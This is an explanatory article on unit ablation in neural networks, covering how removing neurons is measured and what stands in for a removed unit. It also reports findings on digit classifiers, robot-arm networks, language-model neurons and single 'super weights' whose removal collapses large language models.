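# Measuring a neuron's importance by removing it: unit ablation, redundancy and pruning

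## What does it mean to measure a unit by removing it?

Unit ablation measures how much one part of a trained neural network contributes to what the network does. An experimenter switches off a single neuron or a group of them, runs the network on the same data without retraining it or changing anything else, and records how the output changes. A large change suggests that the neuron mattered, but a small change is weaker evidence of unimportance than it appears.

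The idea of measuring a unit by removing it comes from the study of damaged brains. Verma and Kumar (2022), in *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, trace it to the French anatomist Pierre Flourens, who cut out parts of animals' brains and observed which abilities they lost. Animals without a cerebellum lost coordination and balance. Later the physician Paul Broca met a patient who understood speech and could gesture, but whose only spontaneous word was "tan". At autopsy Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe and concluded that it had caused the loss of speech. The reasoning is that if an ability disappears when a region is removed or damaged, the ability depended on that region. The weakness of this reasoning, as *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* points out, is that a patient may have had small strokes or other impairments before the injury.

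Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, note that silencing single neurons in a living brain is technically hard, whereas an experimenter can switch off any unit in an artificial network exactly and record how every other unit responds. Unlike Broca, the experimenter can also switch the unit back on and try the next one.

Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, borrowed the word "ablation" from biology in the 1970s, according to *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025). He used it to mean removing one component of a complex system to find out what it contributed. The word is now also used more loosely, and in many machine-learning papers an "ablation study" compares a model with another version built and trained without some component, to show that the component is worth having. Unit ablation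 is narrower because it removes a unit from a network already trained with it.

People remove units either to understand a network or to shrink it. If removing a unit doesn't hurt performance, it can be deleted permanently to make the network smaller and faster. This is called pruning. In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky's *Skeletonization* proposed a single measurement for both purposes. Hütten and colleagues argue that the two aims differ so much that comparing ablation studies with pruning makes little sense. That seems too strong, since both can use the same measurement, but it is a fair warning that a good way to find units to delete may be a poor way to learn what a unit does.

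### Layers, units and loss

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit has an activation, a single number that depends on the input. To get a unit's activation, the network multiplies the activations in the previous layer by weights (one fixed number per connection), adds up the products, usually adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero.

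During training, an algorithm runs examples through the network and computes a loss, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct one. It then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many rounds, the weights stay fixed and only the activations vary from one input to the next.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed units from a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Its 784 input units hold the pixels of a 28-by-28 image, two hidden layers (layers between input and output) contain 20 and 10 units, and ten output units give a probability for each digit. After training, it labels 94.64% of 10,000 test images correctly. To remove a hidden unit, Meyes and colleagues set all its incoming weights to zero. Because the network has no biases, the unit's weighted input sum and its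 activation are then zero for every image.

Image classifiers are more often convolutional networks, where a unit is larger. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. This produces a map of activations, called a feature map or channel. Because one filter produces the whole map, researchers treat the two as a single unit and remove it at every position at once. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, removed a unit by setting its filter's weights and bias to zero.

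A language model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of a word, from the text before it. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers (for "multilayer perceptron"), which process each position separately. The units in question sit in the MLP layers. If the vector x represents the text at one position, the layer computes

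MLP(x) = f(x W_in) W_out

where W_in and W_out are matrices of weights and f is the nonlinear function. The j-th entry of f(x W_in) is the activation of unit j. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) gives this plain form for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and a gated form for the newer Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2:

MLP(x) = (f(x W_gate) ⊙ x W_up) W_down

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the activation of unit j is the j-th entry of the product. In both forms, setting that entry to zero removes row j of the last matrix from the layer's output and leaves the other rows' contributions unchanged.

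In a language model, researchers must also choose where in the text to remove the unit. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* removes it at every position except the first. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) remove it only at the last position, where the model makes its prediction, and accept that they will miss units that act earlier in the sentence. Their model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 86,016 MLP units in any six layers and about 459,000 across all 32.

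### The ablation effect

Mozer and Smolensky asked how well the network does with a unit and how well it does without it. Let E be the network's total error on a set of examples. For unit i they defined

ρ_i = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

This difference is the ablation effect of unit i. A positive value means the network does worse without the unit, a negative value means it does better, and zero means the loss is the same. Removing a unit normally means setting its activation to zero for every input, though other replacement values are possible and can change the result.

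The definition ties a unit's ablation effect to one network and one set of examples. Suppose a unit in a language model is active only on French text. Its ablation effect is zero when measured on English text, which is correct but applies only to English text.

Why not just look at the weights? A unit with large outgoing weights has, on the face of it, a large influence on the next layer, and reading weights costs nothing. Mozer and Smolensky gave several reasons for not trusting them:

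- The effects of a unit's connections can cancel one another further on.
- The receiving units may be near saturation, the flat part of their nonlinear function, where even a large extra input hardly changes their activation.
- The receiving units may have only small outgoing weights of their own, so that the influence dies out one layer later.
- The unit's activation may be nearly the same for every input. It then does only the work of a bias, and a bias could replace it.

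They backed this up with a toy problem. A network has four inputs, A to D, and the correct output depends on A alone. B and C also correlate with the correct output (0.6 and 0.2), so a network could use them as clues, but it does not need them. D has a correlation of 0. Averaged over 100 training runs, the weights leading out of the inputs were 3.15 for A, 1.23 for B, 0.83 for C and −0.01 for D, which follows the order of the correlations. The harm from removing an input was 5.36 for A and 0.06 for C. So the weight from C was about a quarter of the weight from A, but removing C did only about a ninetieth as much harm. The weights mostly reflected the statistics of the training data, and only removal identified the one input that the network needed.

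Measuring this directly can take a lot of computing time, because each unit requires a complete pass through the examples with that unit switched off. With n units and p examples, that means n × p runs of the network, plus p runs of the intact network for comparison. For the 30 hidden units and 10,000 test images of Meyes and colleagues, n × p is 300,000 runs of a tiny network, which takes little computing time. For every MLP unit in Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, the number on which Shilov and colleagues tested their groups of units, it would be about 4.6 trillion runs of a large network. Mozer and Smolensky already found n × p runs too slow in 1988, so they estimated ρ from a derivative instead.

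### Choosing a yardstick

Mozer and Smolensky subtracted errors, but the same subtraction works with any measure of performance. One can also measure how far removing the unit moves the output. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) mentions both options.

A made-up language model has only three possible next words, and the first is correct. The intact model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The table compares the effects of three removals on these probabilities. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the correct word's probability, as is usual for language models.

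| Probabilities after removal | Top word still correct? | Change in loss | KL divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | yes | 0 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 | no | +0.22 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | yes | −0.59 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

The last two columns compare the new probabilities q with the old ones p, regardless of which word is correct. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of p log(p/q) over all the words. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q. Both are zero when p and q are equal, and they are never negative.

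Only the removal in the middle row changed accuracy. Loss got worse in the middle row, clearly improved in the bottom row and stayed the same in the top row. KL divergence is about ten times as large in the bottom row as in either of the others, but it doesn't show that this removal made the prediction better.

Because accuracy has a threshold, it changes only when a removal moves a wrong answer above the correct one, or the reverse. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) discusses the resulting problem for a method closely related to ablation, in which the experimenter overwrites activations with ones saved from another input. Many components usually contribute to a correct answer. Measured by accuracy, several real contributors can look unimportant because none of them changes the answer alone, and one contributor can look solely responsible because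 it does. Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while individual answers change. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found this in compressed language models, where some answers flip from right to wrong and roughly as many flip from wrong to right.

Loss changes continuously, so it rises even when the network still gives the correct answer but assigns it a lower probability. For some units, this change in confidence is most of the effect of removal. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) examines three "confidence neurons" in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Medium, which shift all the output scores by about the same amount and so regulate how confident the prediction is. Fixing any one of them at its average activation raises the loss. Accuracy would not register a change in confidence alone, because the top-ranked word stays the same.

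A measure can also miss an effect by averaging over too much. Zhou and colleagues removed units from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and recorded the drop in overall accuracy and in accuracy on each class. Removing one unit that responds to waterfalls cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 percentage points. With equal numbers of images per class, the overall drop is the average of the 365 class drops, so a 50-point loss on one class changes overall accuracy by only about 0.14 points, and the unit can look unimportant if only overall accuracy is measured.

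The two scores can even move in opposite directions. When Meyes and colleagues removed unit 3 from the first hidden layer of their digit network, overall accuracy fell by 25.4 percentage points, but accuracy on the digit 5 rose by 5.7. Removing unit 19 from the same layer lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points, mainly through errors on the digit 1. Hütten and colleagues found a similar split between two tasks in DETR, a network that both locates and names the objects in a picture. They zeroed weights in its attention layers rather than removing single units, and in one type of layer this made the locations less accurate and the names slightly more accurate.

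A language model's loss can be measured separately for each type of text, just as a classifier's accuracy can be measured for each class. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) removes units associated with one language and reports the change in loss for each language, which shows whether the harm is confined to that language.

KL divergence needs no correct answer and covers the whole output, so it is useful when nobody has decided in advance which answers to look at. Shilov and colleagues use it for that reason. In one of their results, removing a particular set of six units from Llama-3.1-8B gave a median KL divergence of 4.99 on text ending in the word "an". The probability of the model's original top choice, which averaged 0.57 before the removal, changed by 0.42 on average. That is a very large effect, whereas removing six random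 units left most predictions almost unchanged.

Smaller KL values are harder to read, because the measure is not proportional to the disturbance. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, explains that when a disturbance shifts the scores by a small amount ε, the gap between the two leading words changes in proportion to ε, but KL divergence grows with ε squared. If removing one unit disturbs the output a tenth as much as removing another, it therefore produces about a hundredth of the KL divergence. Across 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 models, Felicio found that the share of predictions in which the top word changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. The number of changed predictions that went with a given KL divergence varied about fourfold across models and kinds of text. None of these copies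 was missing just a single unit, so the exact figures may not apply to removing one unit. Still, it would be unwise to conclude that one model's units matter more than another's because removing them gives a higher KL divergence.

Probabilities also distort the measured effect of removing a unit. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a word's logit, its raw score before conversion to a probability, can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The measure they trust most is the difference between the logits of a right and a wrong answer. They also recommend computing several measures every time, since running the network takes most of the compute and an extra measure adds almost none.

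### Three units, removed one at a time

A network of three units is small enough to work through by hand. Let h1, h2 and h3 be their activations, and suppose that all three equal 1 on the one input of interest. The output is

output = min(1, h1 + h2) + 0.3 h3

The "min" represents saturation. Units 1 and 2 feed into something that cannot go above 1. The target is 1.3 and the loss is the squared error, (output − target)². With all three units present, the output is min(1, 2) + 0.3 = 1.3, which matches the target, so the loss is 0.

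Now set one activation to zero at a time.

| Unit removed | Output | Loss | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | min(1, 0 + 1) + 0.3 = 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | min(1, 1 + 0) + 0.3 = 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | min(1, 1 + 1) + 0 = 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Removing unit 1 or unit 2 alone does not change the error, while removing unit 3 raises it by 0.09. Measuring the change in output instead gives 0.3 for unit 3 but leaves the order the same. The outgoing weights give the opposite order, since units 1 and 2 each have a weight of 1 and unit 3 has a weight of 0.3. Mozer and Smolensky's list covers this case, because the large weights lead into something already saturated, and by their definition only unit 3 has any relevance. Yet units 1 and 2 feed the part that contributes 1.0 of the 1.3 in the output, so it is not obvious that unit 3 is the important one.

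## What should stand in for the removed unit?

The ablation effects in the three-unit network came from setting activations to zero, but other values were possible. Each unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs, so a removed unit's activation has to be replaced with some number. Cutting the unit's connections also sets its contribution to zero, because leaving a term out of a sum is the same as adding zero. The measured effect therefore depends partly on the number chosen.

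### The options

Let a(x) be the unit's activation on input x. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common replacement values and proposes a new one.

Zero ablation sets a(x) to 0 for every input. It needs no data, which makes it the simplest choice.

Mean ablation sets a(x) to the average of a(x′) over a reference dataset. If a unit is active only on French, its average is high on French text and low on mixed text, so mean ablation leaves it more or less on with a French dataset and nearly off with a mixed one. In a language model, the average can also be taken separately at each position in the text, but this can leak information about individual prompts. If only one prompt in the dataset has a 20th token, the "average" at position 20 is that prompt's own activation. Li and Janson avoid this by pooling the positions from the end of the shortest prompt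 onwards.

Resample ablation replaces the unit's activation a(x) with a(x′), where x′ is another input drawn at random. The unit does take that value on some input, but the result varies from draw to draw. In counterfactual ablation, the experimenter chooses x′ so that only the information of interest changes, for instance by using the same sentence with different names. Suitable pairs aren't always available. For example, adding "not" to a sentence also shifts every later word by one position.

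Adding noise replaces the activation a(x) with a(x) + ε, where ε is a random number with mean zero. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) scaled the noise to each unit's variance, because a disturbance of 1 is large for a unit that stays between 0 and 0.1 but tiny for one that ranges up to 100. The noisy activation still carries some information about x. A counterfactual replacement can too, because x′ depends on x. Li and Janson reserve "total ablation" for replacements that carry no information about x, such as zero, the mean or a random resample.

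Their own proposal, optimal ablation, uses the constant that does the least harm:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average over x of L(M(x, a), M(x))

Here M(x) is the intact network's output, M(x, a) is its output with the unit fixed at a, and L is the loss between them. No formula gives a* directly, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. No total ablation can give a lower average loss than a*, because the average loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses from constant replacements, and an average is never lower than its smallest member.

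The three-unit network shows how the options differ. Suppose units 1 and 2 equal 1 on every input, while unit 3 equals 1 on half the inputs and 0 on the rest. The output is then 1 + 0.3 h3. The table gives the average squared difference from the intact output for each way of ablating unit 3.

| Replacement | h3 becomes | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0.045 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.0225 |
| Resample | 0 or 1 at random | 0.045 |
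| Noise (standard deviation 0.5) | h3 + ε | 0.0225 |
| Optimal | 0.5 | 0.0225 |

If a constant c replaces h3, the average loss is 0.3² × (variance of h3 + (mean of h3 − c)²). The variance is 0.25 here, and no constant can reduce it, because it comes from the unit's variation between inputs, which ablation removes. The second term is zero when c is the mean. Li and Janson point out that the mean is the best constant whenever the output is linear in the unit's activation and the loss is squared error, but most real networks meet neither condition.

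### Clamping a unit changes the next layer's biases

Unit k in the next layer receives

b_k + Σ_p w_pk a_p(x)

where b_k is its bias and w_pk is the weight from unit p. If an experimenter fixes unit j at a constant c, this becomes

(b_k + c w_jk) + Σ_{p≠j} w_pk a_p(x)

Clamping a unit to a constant c is the same as deleting it and adding c times its outgoing weights to the next layer's biases, as Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) note in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*. Zero and mean ablation therefore differ only in the biases they leave behind. Zero ablation keeps the old biases, which were trained with the unit present.

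Replacing a unit's output with zero can do great harm even when the unit is useless for telling inputs apart. Suppose a unit outputs 5 on every input and feeds a ReLU unit through a weight of 1. The ReLU unit has learned a bias of −5, which cancels the 5. If the other units contribute s, between 0 and 4, the ReLU unit outputs max(0, s + 5 − 5) = s. Zeroing the constant unit changes this to max(0, s − 5), which is 0 for every s in that range, so whatever the other units were sending through the ReLU unit no longer reaches the output. Mean ablation has no effect here because the constant unit's mean output is also 5.

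Both results are correct, because the trained network depends on the constant but not on the unit for any information about the input. Sietsma and Dow's 1988 pruning rule for constant units uses this difference by deleting the unit and moving its contribution into the biases. Dai and colleagues, who tested whether their simulated robot arms used their memory layer, recommend fixing the layer's state at its average, since the network may have learned a constant offset that zeros would disturb.

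### Lost information and misleading values

Li and Janson divide the harm from an ablation into deletion, the loss of the unit's information about the input, and spoofing, the insertion of a value that misleads later layers. They illustrate this with a classifier that has two possible inputs, x and x′, and relies on one unit to distinguish them. If that information disappeared, a sensible output would give each label a probability of 50%, and the KL divergence from the original output would be log 2, about 0.69. If the experimenter instead inserts the unit's value from x′ while the classifier processes x, all the probability goes to the wrong label and the divergence is infinite.

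A common objection to ablation is that it pushes a network into states that never arose in training, so the measured effect may reflect how the network handles unrealistic activations. People who remove input features, such as pixels, sometimes address this by sampling a replacement from the values that are plausible given the other features. This works poorly inside a network because, according to Li and Janson, the other units in a layer usually determine a unit's value almost exactly. A plausible replacement would therefore be nearly the same as the original value, and nearly any other value would create a combination that never occurred.

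They reply that unfamiliarity is the wrong test. An unfamiliar combination does no harm if later layers treat the new value like the old one, and in the two-input example a familiar value did unlimited harm. This seems right, but it leaves the practical problem of finding a value that doesn't mislead.

Another reply is to train the network with dropout, which sets random units to zero at each training step. In such a network, a zero can mean missing information rather than a particular kind of input. Li and Janson accept that zero ablation then measures deletion more accurately. But dropout also encourages a network to spread the same computation over many units, which reduces the effects the experimenter wants to measure. It also doesn't help explain a network already trained without it.

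Normalisation layers, which rescale activations, make it harder to disturb only one unit. In the simplified form that Li and Janson use, layer normalisation in a transformer divides a vector by its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Zeroing the first entry gives (0, 4), which becomes (0, 1), so the second entry ends up a quarter larger even though only the first was changed. Zeroing a unit that contributes a large constant can thus scale up all the others.

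In networks that use batch normalisation, as many image classifiers do, the effect of setting a unit to zero depends on whether it is done before or after the normalisation. Once training is over, batch normalisation subtracts a stored average from the unit's output and divides by a stored standard deviation, usually followed by a learned scale and shift. Suppose a unit's raw output averages 5 with a standard deviation of 1. Zeroing it before normalisation produces −5, which is five standard deviations below average, while zeroing it after the division but before any scale and shift produces 0, which is the average.

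### Is the mean gentler than zero?

In the three-unit network, mean ablation can never do more harm than zero ablation, but it can in real networks. Morcos and colleagues ablated increasing numbers of feature maps in 11-layer convolutional networks with ReLU units, trained on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). Accuracy fell significantly more when they clamped the maps to their means, computed separately for each position, than when they clamped them to zero. They used zero in all their other experiments.

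One plausible explanation is that a ReLU unit often outputs zero. If it outputs 10 on a tenth of the inputs and 0 on the rest, its mean is 1, a value it never takes, whereas zero matches its output on nine tenths of the inputs. Clamping many such units to their means would give later layers a weak signal of many patterns at once.

Amjad and colleagues could not reproduce the result in general. They trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 100 units on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing, with 50 random starts for each setting. Whether zero or the mean did less harm depended on the activation function, the regularisation (measures such as dropout that discourage overfitting) and the order in which they removed the units. In ReLU networks trained with dropout, zero did less harm, by a wide margin in the second layer. With a penalty on large weights instead of dropout,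 the results were more mixed, and the mean sometimes did less harm. Across these experiments, the mean sometimes did less harm in the first layer, and zero usually did less harm in the second.

The dropout result fits the argument that networks trained with dropout have already had units set to zero during training. The two papers used different architectures, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but together they show that neither value is less disruptive in every network.

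### How much the choice matters in language models

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". They ablated every attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer) and every MLP layer as a whole, one at a time, for a total of 156 components. The table gives each method's average KL divergence from the intact model's output and its rank correlation with counterfactual ablation. A rank correlation of 1 means that the two methods put the components in the same order.

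| Replacement | Average effect | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 0.907 |

For the median component, the effect of optimal ablation was 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of that of resample ablation and 33.0% of that of mean ablation. Since the fitted constant used in optimal ablation also carries no information about the input, Li and Janson attribute the additional effect of the other methods to spoofing. If they are right, most of the effect of zero ablation here was damage from the zeros themselves. That share may well be smaller for single units, because a head or an MLP layer outputs dozens or hundreds of numbers, and replacing them all can go wrong in many more ways than replacing one.

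Optimal ablation has its own weaknesses. Li and Janson concede that some components may have no neutral value, and that ablating many components at once may let the fitted constants activate mechanisms that the intact model wasn't using. The method also needs a separate fit for every unit, which takes a lot of computation in a model with hundreds of thousands of units.

Zero remains common in studies from 2025 and 2026. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) zeroes 2,672 of the 36,864 MLP units in Pythia-160M, a small research model. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares zero with the mean in models that score other models' answers, and chooses zero because mean ablation gave more variable results. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) uses the mean as its main method for attention heads and zero as a harsher check. *Modular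 Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) applies counterfactual, mean and zero ablation to the 0.1% of units most strongly linked to each domain of tasks in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Under all three methods, removing a domain's own units hurt performance on that domain's tasks more than removing another domain's units did.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call zero "an arbitrary value" but use it for their main results, then repeat them with the mean. They ablated groups of MLP units selected for six tasks in five models. The accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.80 to 0.98, depending on how they selected the groups. The two methods differed most in two Llama-3.2-3B models. With one selection method, zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy in those models by 48% and 49% of its original value, after subtracting the loss from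 ablating a random group of the same size. The corresponding drops with the mean were 39% and 36%.

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, offer a reason why the choice between zero and mean ablation matters in some models and not others. Their units are entries of the residual stream, the running vector to which each transformer layer adds its output. For each of 67 grammatical patterns, they ablated the 1% of units that responded most differently to correct and incorrect sentences. The accuracy drops under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in the five models were within about a thousandth of zero, so both methods replaced each unit with nearly the same number, whereas many averages in GPT-2 were far from zero.

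Switching from zero to mean ablation also affected the control, in which random units were removed. Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. With mean ablation, the drops were 7.9 and 5.8, so the selected units stood out much less.

These comparisons test groups the researchers had already chosen, and a group's total effect can stay the same while the ranking of its members changes. Li and Janson's figures are more relevant to rankings, although they cover heads and layers rather than single units. Zero ablation had a correlation of 0.590 with the counterfactual method, so the two methods often rank two components in opposite orders.

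## How much harm does removing one unit do?

The harm from removing one unit ranges from none to total failure. In a very small network, most units matter at least a little. In a large language model, removing a typical unit can have no visible effect, yet deleting one particular weight can leave the model unable to write a sentence. Most of the experiments behind these findings replaced the removed value with zero, so some of the harm may come from the zeros themselves.

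### Small networks

Meyes and colleagues removed the 20 units in the first hidden layer of their digit classifier one at a time. Removing unit 12 lowered overall accuracy the most, by 44.5 percentage points. Accuracy fell by more than 80 points on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, by around 30 on 6 and 8, and by less than 10 on the rest. Removing unit 20 lowered overall accuracy by 14.6 points, mainly through errors on 1, 6 and 9, and removing unit 6 lowered it by only 1.4.

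Only units 11, 13 and 18 could be removed with as little harm as unit 6. Removing any of the other 16 did noticeable harm, which is unsurprising when just 20 units have to carry all the network's information about the image. After training, the incoming weights of the four harmless units still had much the same distribution as their random starting values. Meyes and colleagues trained 20 more networks from different starting weights and found that, across their 400 first-layer units, removing a unit tended to do more harm the more its incoming weights had changed. Training seems to have made little use of the harmless units.

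Removing unit 3 raised accuracy on the digit 5. Meyes and colleagues suggest that training leads the network to misclassify a few examples of one digit in order to classify many more of the others correctly, and that removing a unit can partly reverse this.

Dai and colleagues studied networks that steer two simulated robot arms, Fetch and Jaco, towards a target seen through a camera. They zeroed one channel at a time in each network's two convolutional layers and counted how many target positions the arm still reached, out of 80 for Fetch and 125 for Jaco. Removing any one channel barely affected Fetch. The results varied much more for Jaco, which has the harder task because its targets can be anywhere in a three-dimensional space rather than on a table top. A few channels in the first layer mattered a great deal, while the effects in the second layer were more alike.

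The scoring may hide some of the effects on Fetch. An arm succeeds if it comes within 10 centimetres of the target's centre, so a channel could improve its aim without changing the score. Some removals raised the success rate, but only in conditions that were absent from the network's training and where it already performed badly, such as with a noisy camera image.

The removals didn't support Dai and colleagues' expectation that training with randomly changing colours and textures would make the networks more redundant, and so less sensitive to losing a channel. They did show that visualising a channel can miss its importance. A search for the image that most activated one first-layer channel in a Jaco network produced an almost black picture, as if the channel were dead, but removing it cut the success rate from 81% to 72%.

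### Typical units in a language model

Testing every unit of a large language model separately takes a lot of compute, so the evidence about typical units comes mostly from samples and groups. Shilov and colleagues removed six random units with little effect, and an earlier study, *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (2021), zeroed much larger groups. In most of its set-ups, zeroing about 400 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, did not change the error rate. It's much more likely that most of these neurons contribute very little to that error rate than that their individual effects cancel out within the group.

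*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) removes neurons one at a time, by fixing each at its mean. It compares 100 random neurons with six "entropy neurons", which regulate how confident the model's predictions are, and measures the change in loss in two ways. The total effect is the change from ordinary ablation. The direct effect is the change when the experimenters hold the scale of the final layer normalisation fixed, so that removing the neuron can't rescale everything else. For some entropy neurons, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total, so most of the harm from removing them came from the change of scale rather than from the loss of their contributions to particular words.

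A random sample of 100 units is also too small to reliably include a rare indispensable one. If exactly one of the 459,000 MLP units in Llama-3.1-8B were indispensable, the sample would include it about once in 4,600 tries. Researchers have to search for such a unit deliberately.

### One weight that breaks a model

The most dramatic effect came from removing a single weight, which is smaller than a unit. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one of the roughly seven billion weights in Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

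As a control, they kept that weight and deleted the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than it. Accuracy was still 69.2% and perplexity 6.08. This is a tougher comparison than deleting random weights, because it rules out the weight's size as the explanation for the damage.

Yu and colleagues call such a weight a super weight. The one in Llama-7B connects unit 7003 of an early MLP layer to entry 3968 of the residual stream. It turns the unit's unusually large activation into an even larger number, which stays in the residual stream through all the later layers. Deleting the weight shrinks this "super activation" by 75% and makes the model more likely to predict common function words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

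To measure how much of the damage came from losing the super activation, Yu and colleagues deleted the weight but restored the activation where it first appears. Accuracy rose to about 50%, which recovered about 42% of the loss. They had also found that the super activation has the same size and position whatever the prompt, so it carries no information about the input. A large part of the harm therefore came from removing a constant that later layers relied on, as in the earlier example of the unit that always outputs 5.

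None of this is strictly unit ablation, because Yu and colleagues removed only the super weight. Zeroing unit 7003 would delete that weight along with the unit's other outgoing weights, so the unit is presumably indispensable too. Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model. Phi-3-mini has six, and the published coordinates show that they belong to two units, three in each.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test on five models, using the published coordinates to delete between one and six weights from each. All five models collapsed. Mistral-7B was the only one that had a single weight deleted, and its accuracy on a set of school science questions fell from 80.3% to 25.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In OLMo-7B, deleting two weights raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024,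 but accuracy on the same questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model answers correctly if it gives the right option a lower perplexity than the three others, and it can often still do that even when it can no longer write coherent text.

Subramanian and colleagues then zeroed the two largest weights in each of five other models, with no measurable effect. They conclude that the collapse "does not universally apply to all LLMs", but the experiment doesn't quite support that. In these five models they searched by size, whereas Yu and colleagues had searched for layers where both the input and the output of the last MLP matrix spike. The result shows that size is a poor way to find super weights, but the five models may still have some.

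Mixture-of-experts models seem less fragile. Each of their layers holds many separate MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of experts are pivotal in these models, although removing an expert means removing a whole set of units. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, looked for pivotal single weights. Zeroing the candidates made Qwen3-MoE incoherent, but three other models still wrote normally. Wesel's untested guess is that the training penalties for relying too heavily on one expert also stop any single weight from becoming indispensable, and that Qwen3-MoE is an exception because its training applied them more loosely.

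### Small sets that break a model

Three other studies report that models collapse after losing a small share of their neurons, but all three remove neurons in sets: *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2025), *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) and *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026).

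| Study | Models | Basis for choosing neurons | Set that causes collapse | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | 21 language models, 0.5 to 72 billion weights | Sensitivity to noise in the input | 3 to 45 neurons | Up to 1,000 random neurons, 10 trials: gradual rise in perplexity |
| Lu and colleagues | 2 vision-language models, 7 billion weights | Size of activation, in one model multiplied by the gradient | 4 or 5 neurons in one model, 1,000 or more in the other | Equal number of random neurons: "negligible", no figures |
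| Siam and colleagues | 4 maths and code models, 1.5 and 7 billion weights | Stronger response to the target task than to other tasks | About 10% of MLP units | Two random draws, set against removal of the least selective units |

The word "neuron" means different things in these studies. Siam and colleagues remove MLP units in the usual sense. Most of the neurons that Qin and colleagues remove, and the sets of four that Lu and colleagues remove, are entries in an MLP layer's output vector. Zeroing one of these deletes what every unit in the layer contributes to that entry, including anything that passes through a super weight. Qin and colleagues also count far more neurons than there are MLP units. Their figures imply about 226 million in Llama-3-8B, roughly 500 times its number of MLP units, so their claim to have broken a model by removing three neurons out of 1.1 billion understates the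 fraction removed.

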